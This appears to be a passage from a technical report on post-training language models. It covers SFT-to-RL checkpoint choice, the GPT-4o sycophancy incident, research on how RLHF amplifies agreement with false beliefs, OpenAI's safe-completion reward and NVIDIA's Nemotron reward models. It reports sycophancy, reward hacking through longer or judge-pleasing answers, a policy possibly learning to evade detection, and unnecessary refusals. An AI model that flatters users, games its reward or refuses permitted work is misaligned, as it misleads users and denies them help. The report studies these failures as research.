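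A checkpoint's accuracy can be a misleading guide to how much it will improve under GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses to the same problem. Suppose checkpoint A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while checkpoint B has a 40% chance of solving any problem. A is more accurate, but all of its responses to a given problem earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. Nearly every group of 16 responses from B contains both right and wrong answers.

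Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 responses is correct, is 50% for checkpoint A and almost 100% for checkpoint B. Kang and colleagues compared pass@64 with ordinary accuracy and with the loss on held-out SFT examples. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the final score, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Model and what varied | SFT accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
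|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, number of examples and epochs | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, number of examples and epochs | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, choice of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, choice of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

SFT accuracy is still informative, but the other two measures are better. Held-out loss works only for checkpoints trained on the same kind of data, since otherwise it also reflects differences between the datasets.

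Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, kept the data fixed and varied the SFT loss. On logic puzzles, Qwen3 1.7B scored best after SFT with a loss that counts only tokens to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability. After identical reinforcement learning, the model trained with that loss ranked last. Pass rates over many samples didn't always predict the final ranking either, so Pass@64 may be less reliable for comparing losses than for comparing datasets.

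Their remedy, PEAR, gives less weight to tokens that lead somewhere the model would rarely go by itself. In one version, leaving out a discount factor, the weight on token *t* is

$$G_t = \prod_{j>t} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})}$$

where π_data is the model that wrote the example. Suppose two tokens remain after token *t*. If the data model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the model in training gives them 0.3 and 0.2, the weight is 0.06/0.72, or about 0.08. With PEAR, Qwen3 1.7B solved 38.3% of the puzzles after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.1% after ordinary SFT on the same data.

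The best amount of SFT before reinforcement learning differs between studies. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained agents to navigate software screens, the model with one epoch of SFT started reinforcement learning with a lower reward than models with up to five epochs, but learned faster and finished highest. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), which tested whether models could combine skills they had learned separately, found that too little SFT can also be a problem. Results after reinforcement learning jumped once the SFT loss had fallen to about 0.16, peaked at around 0.05, and didn't get worse even when the model had nearly memorised its examples.

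A likely explanation is that SFT helps most when the model lacks a skill that reinforcement learning needs, and can do harm when it mainly narrows the range of the model's responses. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly suggests that the right method depends on what the base model can already do, and recommends judging a checkpoint by how well it could perform after further training.

Kang, Zhang and their colleagues mainly studied tasks with checkable answers. Their results may not fully apply to RLHF, because a learned reward model usually gives different scores to different responses even when all are wrong. Checkpoint A would still receive a training signal, though it might be inaccurate.

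### Limite 1B and Mellum 2

*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter maths model from the company Paradigma. After training it on millions of filtered solutions, the team alternated SFT with RLVR and aimed each stage at areas where the current checkpoint was still weak. Later reinforcement learning stages used a learned value model to assign credit to the different parts of a long solution.

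Limite scored 94.0% on the 2026 AIME. The report's main results don't separate the effect of alternating stages from the effect of Limite's maths-heavy pretraining. Limite specialises in maths and had only light instruction training. It may misread a request outside maths or solve a loosely related maths problem instead.

Mellum 2, a JetBrains coding assistant with 12 billion parameters (2.5 billion active), has a simpler pipeline. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as SFT followed by RLVR on maths and executable code, with no learned reward model. JetBrains made one version that answers directly and another that reasons first. Omitting the reward model makes sense for a product that mainly writes code, which a program can test. But Mellum 2 also holds conversations, and its RLVR rewards don't measure tone or whether a refusal is appropriate,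 so it has to learn these mostly from its SFT examples.

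## OpenAI in 2025: a sycophantic GPT-4o and safe-completion training

Two cases from OpenAI in 2025 show how much the composition of the reward affects an assistant's tone and refusals. In April, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, trained with a new reward that multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety.

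### The April update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and many had begun asking it for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained updates to GPT-4o. It started with a pretrained model, did SFT on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then ran reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals were based on whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave.

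The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from 29 April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

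Neither post gives the signals' weights, but an invented example shows how a signal can lose influence even if the signal itself stays the same. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the reward is a weighted average of a primary signal and a user-feedback signal.

| Response | Primary signal | User feedback | Reward, weights 90/10 | Reward, weights 75/25 | Reward, weights 60/40 |
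|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.770 | 0.725 | 0.680 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.630 | 0.675 | 0.720 |

The primary signal always scores the candid response higher, but with weights of 60/40 the flattering one gets the higher total reward. If two separate changes each moved 15 points of weight to user feedback, either one alone would leave the candid response ahead, so only a test of both together would reveal the problem.

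Training can turn a small lead in reward into a large change in behaviour. Suppose the reference model writes the two responses equally often and β is 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective would then flatter the user 0.09% of the time with the first set of weights, 7.6% with the second and 88% with the third. Real training doesn't reach this policy, but it moves towards it.

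### What the tests missed

The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests the company used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI also A/B tested the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. These tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Part of the evidence for the update was therefore the same kind of feedback that the model had been trained to get. Anthropic's 2022 check for over-optimisation had a similar weakness, because both of its reward models learned from the same crowdworkers.

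The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom said before launch that the model "felt" slightly off. However, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

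OpenAI then said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. It also planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when training on feedback.

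### Preference data and agreement

Feedback other than thumbs-up ratings can also reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the same bias in the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52B reward model trained on the same data.

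Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the features that best predicted whether a response would be preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

Sharma and colleagues then used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. This was a severe test, because the crowdworkers weren't allowed to look anything up and the researchers had selected each agreeing answer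 from 4,096 samples to make it convincing.

Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. Best-of-n sampling from a different policy, using the same reward model, made responses less likely to repeat the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed too.

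Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let *p* be the share of the reference model's responses that agree with it, and Δ the average reward of those responses minus the average reward of the ones that correct the user. In this report's notation, a small amount of optimisation changes the share by approximately

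$$p\,(1-p)\,\frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

Agreement becomes more common if Δ is positive and less common if it is negative. When Δ/β is 0.2, a model that agrees half the time would agree about 5 percentage points more often, but one that agrees 1% of the time would agree only 0.2 points more often. An SFT model that reliably corrects users therefore leaves little sycophancy for reinforcement learning to amplify. With stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring responses matter most, and a few of them can reverse the direction of the change in agreement.

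A majority preference for agreement isn't enough to make Δ positive. Suppose labellers prefer an agreeing response to each of nine corrections 55% of the time, but prefer a tenth, especially clear correction to the agreeing response 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing response scores 0.20 above each of the nine and 2.94 below the tenth. On average it scores 0.11 below the corrections, so Δ is negative.

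To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each factual question in a set and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As *n* grew, best-of-*n* sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

They also derived a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The right penalty keeps agreement at its original level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. They didn't train a model with this remedy. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy might learn to evade detection.

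Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that the human bias toward agreeable responses is weaker and less uniform than the usual explanation of sycophancy suggests. They used a language model to grade how far responses in three preference datasets agreed with a claim by the user, and whether the claim deserved agreement. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

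| Difference (percentage points) | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Accurate factual claims | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement therefore concerns claims that are true. But on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own questions, the preference was especially strong when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings also come from the person who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that bias would be greatest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone whose prompt reflects a mistaken belief will favour answers that confirm it. This can't fully explain the Chatbot Arena figure, since HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also judged answers to their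 own prompts.

Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". The team trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using a judge that followed the instructions. After 1,000 steps, the models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models whose judge favoured the opposite of each value. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

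The study is also relevant to memory, which OpenAI had said could worsen sycophancy in some cases. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised wrongful agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. The profiles were synthetic, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

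### From judging the request to judging the response

Safe-completion training dealt with a different conflict, between helping users and withholding dangerous information. OpenAI had trained earlier models, including its reasoning model o3, either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on how harmful the request seemed. This works badly for dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses.

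*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how o3 responded to a question about the electrical circuit needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. The model gave detailed specifications when the question read like a technical exercise but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, even though the information requested was the same and equally dangerous.

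The new method changed both stages of training. For SFT, OpenAI gave a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant safety policy and recorded its reasoning and answer. It discarded examples that another model judged unsafe, then trained on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt. As in Anthropic's context distillation, the model learned to respond as if it had the text in front of it. OpenAI had already used this procedure, called deliberative alignment, for o1 and o3, but had told the model to choose between complying and refusing. Now the model chose from three kinds of response:

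- a direct answer, if the request was harmless;
- a "safe completion", which gives general guidance but leaves out details that would make it dangerous;
- a refusal with a brief reason and safer alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illegal activity from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. A model could therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not usable instructions. It still had to refuse anyone who clearly stated a wish to cause harm, even if the information was otherwise allowed.

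### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

In reinforcement learning, two reward models scored each final response from 0 to 1. The safety score *s* was 1 for a response that followed the policy, 0 for a severe violation and somewhere between for a minor one. The helpfulness score *h* could be high either because the response did what the user asked or because it offered useful alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. The reward was their product:

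$$r = h \times s$$

The following scores for the firework question are invented for illustration.

| Response | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in one sentence | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Withholds the figures, but points to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offers a checklist | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Gives full specifications | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The partial answer gets six times the reward of either alternative. Under refusal training, the best response would have been the full answer if OpenAI had classed the question as harmless, or the refusal if it had classed it as harmful.

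Multiplying the scores also means that extra helpfulness raises the reward more when a response is safer. Raising *h* by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward of a completely safe response, but only 0.01 to that of a response with a safety score of 0.1. If OpenAI had added the scores, the gain would have been the same for both. The product uses both scores for every response, unlike the threshold rule for Llama 2-Chat, which used one or the other.

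Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety policy, but multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores doesn't strictly enforce that policy. A fully helpful answer with a minor violation and a safety score of 0.7 would get a reward of 0.70, more than the partial answer in the table. Only a safety score of zero rules out any reward for a violation. How strictly the policy is enforced therefore depends on how harshly the safety model scores borderline responses.

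This reward might not have prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy either. Praise for a bad business plan might break no safety rule, in which case *s* would be 1 and the reward would equal *h*. If the helpfulness model had learned to favour flattery, multiplying its score by *s* would not correct that.

### Comparison with refusal training

OpenAI compared the methods on two pairs of models. The models in the first pair both resembled its small reasoning model o4-mini and differed only in safety training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in architecture, data and general ability. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each, graded by a reasoning model.

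In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale for malicious ones. The scale gave a bare refusal 1 point, a response with safety education 2 and one with concrete alternatives 3, so a model could gain a point or two on malicious prompts just by refusing more constructively. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was higher than o3's by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

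Unsafe responses also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, the two models were about equally safe on these prompts, and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

In one small setback, the controlled safe-completion model gave more unsafe responses to malicious prompts about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. A reward that gives partial credit for minor violations could produce this pattern.

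Reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, with three to five of them judging each pair.

| | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe (%) | 87 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness (%) | 30 | 53 | 32 | 56 |

The share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The controlled pair is the better evidence for the method itself, and there helpfulness improved much more than safety. The paper doesn't report the sizes of the two reward models, so it's unclear from the experiment whether size affected the balance between helpfulness and safety.

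According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company used safe-completion training for both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, still uses the term. It has separate sections on safe completions for users under 18 and on "agentic" safe completions, which extend the idea to models that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models, also covers safe completions, including those for younger users. The shared name doesn't establish that OpenAI still calculates the reward as it did for GPT-5.

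## Nemotron-Cascade and Nemotron 3: reward models larger than the policy

For Nemotron-Cascade, released in December 2025, NVIDIA used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the reward model was 9 and 5.1 times their size. Later that month, it used a larger reward model, with 235 billion parameters, for Nemotron 3 Nano, a small mixture-of-experts model. RLHF was the first reinforcement learning stage for Nemotron-Cascade but the last for Nemotron 3 Super.

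### Two stages of SFT, five of reinforcement learning

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from Alibaba's Qwen3 base models. Users can choose whether the 8B model reasons at length before it answers or answers directly, while the 14B model always reasons first.

SFT had two stages of one epoch each. In the first, examples had up to 16,000 tokens and covered general chat, maths, science and code. The second raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and added tool use and software repair. DeepSeek's models wrote most of the responses. For general prompts, an updated version of R1 wrote one response with reasoning and DeepSeek-V3 wrote another without it, so the 8B model trained on both kinds of response to the same prompt. For the second stage, the team dropped maths problems that R1 had solved in under 2,000 tokens, which left 163,000 of 353,000.

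Reinforcement learning then covered one kind of task at a time: RLHF, checkable instructions, maths, competitive programming and software repair. DeepSeek had mixed tasks in the same stage when it trained R1. Separate stages are easier to run, because a program can check a maths answer almost instantly but needs much longer to test code, which delays a batch that contains both. Separate stages also let developers choose settings for each task.

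Each stage can undo the one before. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is less prone to this than SFT because the policy generates its own training responses, so training keeps reinforcing old behaviour that still earns reward. Every stage used GRPO with one update per batch of fresh responses. Most stages had no KL penalty, and the final models were trained without one at any stage.

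### Why RLHF came first

After SFT, the models tended to reason for too long and repeat themselves. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, small and medium-sized SFT checkpoints failed to finish 15% to 20% of their AIME solutions, and an unfinished solution gets no credit. RLHF made the responses shorter and less repetitive, which left more of the token limit for useful reasoning.

The team first tried putting maths and code training before RLHF. Starting maths training from an RLHF model worked better, because the model began with higher accuracy and needed fewer steps.

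The table shows scores after SFT, after RLHF and after all five stages. LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix.

| | 8B: SFT | RLHF | Final | 14B: SFT | RLHF | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard, difficult chat | 70.0 | 90.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 93.1 | 89.5 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.9 |
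| AIME 2025, maths | 72.8 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 71.1 | 63.1 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 37.2 | 34.5 | 38.8 | 43.1 |

RLHF accounts for 10.5 points of the 8B model's 14.4-point gain on LiveCodeBench and 9.2 points of the 14B model's 11.5-point gain, although its prompts included no competitive programming. It contributed much less to the gains in maths.

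It is less clear how much of this came from the reward model's judgement of quality. Responses during RLHF could have at most 12,000 tokens. The reward model normally scored only the final answer, but if the policy hadn't finished reasoning, the reward model scored the whole unfinished text, usually very low. Training therefore pushed the policy to finish quickly, however the reward model scored its finished answers. Wang and colleagues don't report a run that rewarded only brevity, which would separate the two effects. The next stage, on checkable instructions, shortened the 8B model's reasoning on LiveCodeBench by another 20%, and accuracy fell by half a point, so by then shorter reasoning was no longer an advantage in itself.

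The main drawback was the fall in IFEval scores. Wang and colleagues attribute it to overlap between the RLHF prompts and IFEval's, and to a reward model that gave more weight to qualities people like than to strict compliance. For example, if a user asks for exactly three bullet points, such a reward model might give a higher score to a fuller answer with four.

Training on checkable instructions more than repaired the damage, but it could also harm chat quality, because a badly written summary can still pass a length check. The team therefore used the reward model again for the 14B model. A response got 0 if it broke any instruction, and 1 plus a quality score between 0 and 1 if it followed them all. The team trained the 8B model at this stage only in its direct-answer mode, without the reward model. ArenaHard scores fell by 2.1 points for the 8B model and 2.9 for the 14B model, then changed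 little in the remaining stages.

DeepSeek limited preference training to the last 400 steps of R1's training, after seeing coding scores fall as the reward rose. NVIDIA ran RLHF for about 800 steps of 128 prompts with eight responses each, or about 820,000 responses, and coding improved. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model was as large as R1 and far larger than NVIDIA's, so the ratio of reward model size to policy size alone can't explain the difference. R1 had already been through long reasoning training, whereas Nemotron-Cascade went straight from SFT to RLHF, when its reasoning still contained a lot of waste.

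### The 72B reward model

NVIDIA built the reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on 82,000 preference pairs. About 10,000 came from HelpSteer2, the human-rated set used to train Nemotron-4's reward model, and 36,000 from its successor HelpSteer3, after the team dropped pairs that annotators had rated as about equal. The remaining 36,000 or so were synthetic.

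To make a synthetic pair, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote a prompt to be slightly off-topic. A question about pruning an apple tree might become one about planting it. A newer, stronger version of DeepSeek-V3 answered the altered prompt, and the original version answered the real one. The team then paired both answers with the real prompt and marked the weaker model's answer as preferred. Because the rejected answer is just as polished, a reward model can't use style to pick the better answer and has to judge whether each one addresses the prompt. The team also asked strong models to write answers with subtle errors, but this didn't work.

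Training for one epoch gave the best results. Starting from a base model already trained on 15 million preference pairs helped early on, but the ordinary base model caught up and finished slightly ahead, scoring 95.2% on RewardBench against 94.1%. Anthropic found in 2021 that the benefit of such pretraining shrank as the data for the target task grew.

Reasoning models made poor starting points for this kind of reward model. One based on Qwen3 14B in its reasoning mode scored 46.4% on RewardBench, slightly worse than guessing, and 91.7% with reasoning turned off. One based on the older Qwen2.5 14B scored 93.2%.

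RLHF used only prompts from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar ones often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The team also removed maths and competitive programming prompts, for which a program gives a more reliable reward than the reward model. In an early experiment, leaving the maths prompts in lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

### Reward models from 7B to 72B

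To test the effect of reward model size, NVIDIA trained the same policy against reward models of four sizes, from the same size as the policy to about ten times its size. The policy was AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, an earlier NVIDIA model for maths and code.

| Reward model | RewardBench (%) | Hard chat comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 91.98 | 85.09 |
| 14B | 93.22 | 87.72 |
| 32B | 93.56 | 89.04 |
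| 72B | 95.15 | 89.69 |

The policy trained with the 72B reward model had the best ArenaHard score under style control, which adjusts for features such as length that can sway a judge. With the 7B reward model, the ArenaHard score depended heavily on whether style control was on. The policy trained with the 7B model had raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while response length was much more stable with the 72B model. AIME 2025 accuracy was about 3% higher with the 72B model than with the 7B one. The choice of reward model changed code scores by less than 1%.

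Reward models that scored low on RewardBench usually led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not always lead to the best policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that, with most scores now above 90%, small differences in score matter less than how easily a policy can exploit the reward model.

This agrees with the 2022 experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which larger reward models were harder to exploit, and extends the finding to reward models up to 24 times the size of their largest proxy. The comparison is a little unfair to the small reward models because all four runs used the recipe NVIDIA had chosen for the 72B model, which leaves out several measures that small ones need. It also provides no evidence about reward models smaller than the policy.

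### Stabilising a small reward model

Wang and colleagues describe three measures for RLHF runs that threaten to collapse. One is the familiar KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001.

Another changes how the loss averages over tokens. NVIDIA's usual, token-level loss averages over all the tokens in a batch, so long responses count for more. If one response has 1,000 tokens and another 9,000, the longer one supplies 90% of the loss. A sequence-level loss averages within each response first, so each would supply half. Switching to it limited the growth in response length.

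The remaining measure, reward shaping, limits the influence of extreme scores. A Bradley–Terry reward model can output any number, so a single extreme score can dominate an update. NVIDIA subtracted the group's mean from each score, divided the result by the group's standard deviation and applied the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. A score one standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.76 and a score three standard deviations above becomes 0.995, so the second reward is only 1.3 times the first instead of three times.

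The table gives the best checkpoint from each run before any collapse.

| Reward model | Policy | Measures | Step | ArenaHard | With style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | AceReason 7B | KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7B | AceReason 7B | KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 7B | AceReason 7B | all three | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72B | Nemotron-Cascade 8B | all three | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
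| 72B | Nemotron-Cascade 8B | none | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

With the 7B reward model, the number of stable steps rose from 350 to 950. The 350-step run already had the KL penalty, so the increase came from the other two measures. The last 400 steps were of doubtful value. Adding reward shaping raised the plain ArenaHard score by 2.1 points but lowered the style-controlled score by 0.8 and AIME accuracy by 2 points, which suggests that the policy was partly learning a style that the judge scores highly. A more stable run also gives the policy more time to exploit a weak reward model.

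The 72B reward model did slightly better without any of the measures. But the two reward models were used to train different policies, one an older specialist and the other a new SFT model that was far better at chat, so the policy may account for some of the stability that Wang and colleagues attribute to the larger reward model.

### A 235B judge for Nemotron 3 Nano

Nemotron 3 Nano has 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the model, describes SFT followed by RLVR on many tasks at once, then RLHF, then more RLVR. For RLHF, NVIDIA replaced the scoring layer with a generative reward model built from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. The reward model has 7.4 times as many total parameters as the policy and 6.9 times as many active parameters.

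The judge takes a conversation and two candidate responses, and writes out its reasoning about the strengths and weaknesses of each. It then gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the pair a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Although Qwen3's reasoning mode had failed as the basis for a scoring layer, a reasoning model suits this task because it can work through the comparison before scoring the responses.

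NVIDIA trained the judge itself by reinforcement learning, using GRPO. With *h*₁ and *h*₂ for its helpfulness scores, *q* for its ranking and asterisks for the correct values, the reward was

$$R = -10\,F - |h_1 - h_1^*| - |h_2 - h_2^*| - |q - q^*|$$

where *F* is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the correct values are 4, 2 and a ranking of 2, a judge that answers 5, 2 and 1 gets −2. The training data came from HelpSteer3, votes from Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety pairs. Each pair appeared in both orders, so that the judge wouldn't learn to favour whichever response came first.

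Five open models wrote the candidate responses for the safety pairs. For a harmful prompt, the preferred response was safe and the rejected one was harmful, often because NVIDIA had used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. For a harmless prompt, the preferred response answered the question and the rejected one was an unnecessary refusal, which NVIDIA produced with a template. Because refusals appear among both the preferred and the rejected responses, the judge can't score well by always favouring them. The design is sensible, but its effect is hard to assess because the main results for Nemotron 3 Nano include no test of safety or unnecessary refusals.

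During RLHF, the policy generated 16 responses to each prompt. NVIDIA arranged them in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons rather than the 120 (16 × 15 / 2) needed to compare every pair. Each response appears in two comparisons, once as the first response and once as the second, and its reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores.

If the judge gives both responses the same helpfulness score, the ranking *q* breaks the tie. NVIDIA adds 3.5 − *q* to the first response's score and subtracts the same amount from the second's. Two responses that both score 4, with a ranking of 2, end up with 5.5 and 2.5. Oddly, that gap of 3 is larger than the gap of 2 between responses that the judge scores 5 and 3.

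### Controlling length

Under this reward, responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* distinguishes this from reward hacking because the judge was given only the final answer. The policy was using longer reasoning to produce better answers, as R1-Zero had, but most chat prompts don't need the extra reasoning.

NVIDIA's remedy is to compare lengths within each group of 16 responses. The response with the shortest reasoning gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the others fall in between in proportion to their length. The trainer subtracts the group's average weight, multiplies by 0.5 and adds the result to the reward, then does the same for the length of the answer. In a group of four with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the reasoning adjustment raises the reward of the shortest by 0.22 and lowers that of the longest by 0.28.

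Responses to a hard question aren't penalised just because it needs long reasoning, since they will all be long. But the length adjustments for the shortest and longest responses always differ by 0.5, even if the responses differ by only ten tokens. GRPO has a similar weakness when it divides by the standard deviation.

The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer each get a further 0.5, but only if their quality score is in roughly the top fifth of the group. Verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

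### RLHF moves later

Nemotron 3 Super has 120.6 billion parameters, 12.7 billion of them active. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning began with RLVR in 21 environments at once, moved on to software engineering, and finished with RLHF. A short step after that trained only the extra layers that speed up text generation.

The judge was again based on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, but this time NVIDIA trained it to follow written principles, which let the team steer the policy's behaviour on subjects like safety and the model's identity. The judge also supplied rewards throughout the multi-environment stage, so the preference signal was present from the start of reinforcement learning, although the stage devoted to it came last. Two of the 21 environments dealt with safety, one to reduce false refusals and the other to improve resistance to jailbreaks. The main results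 cover only the finished model, so they don't show how much the final RLHF stage added.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, returned to training mostly one kind of task at a time, starting from the same base model as Nemotron 3 Nano. They kept GRPO with one update per fresh batch, but changed the order:

1. checkable instructions
2. science questions, tool use and structured output, trained together
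3. on-policy distillation
4. RLHF
5. long documents
6. competitive programming
7. software engineering

The distillation step repairs losses from earlier stages. The team took three checkpoints from its own pipeline as teachers, one each for maths, chat and the tasks in the second stage. The student writes a response, and each token *y_t* gets an advantage of

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

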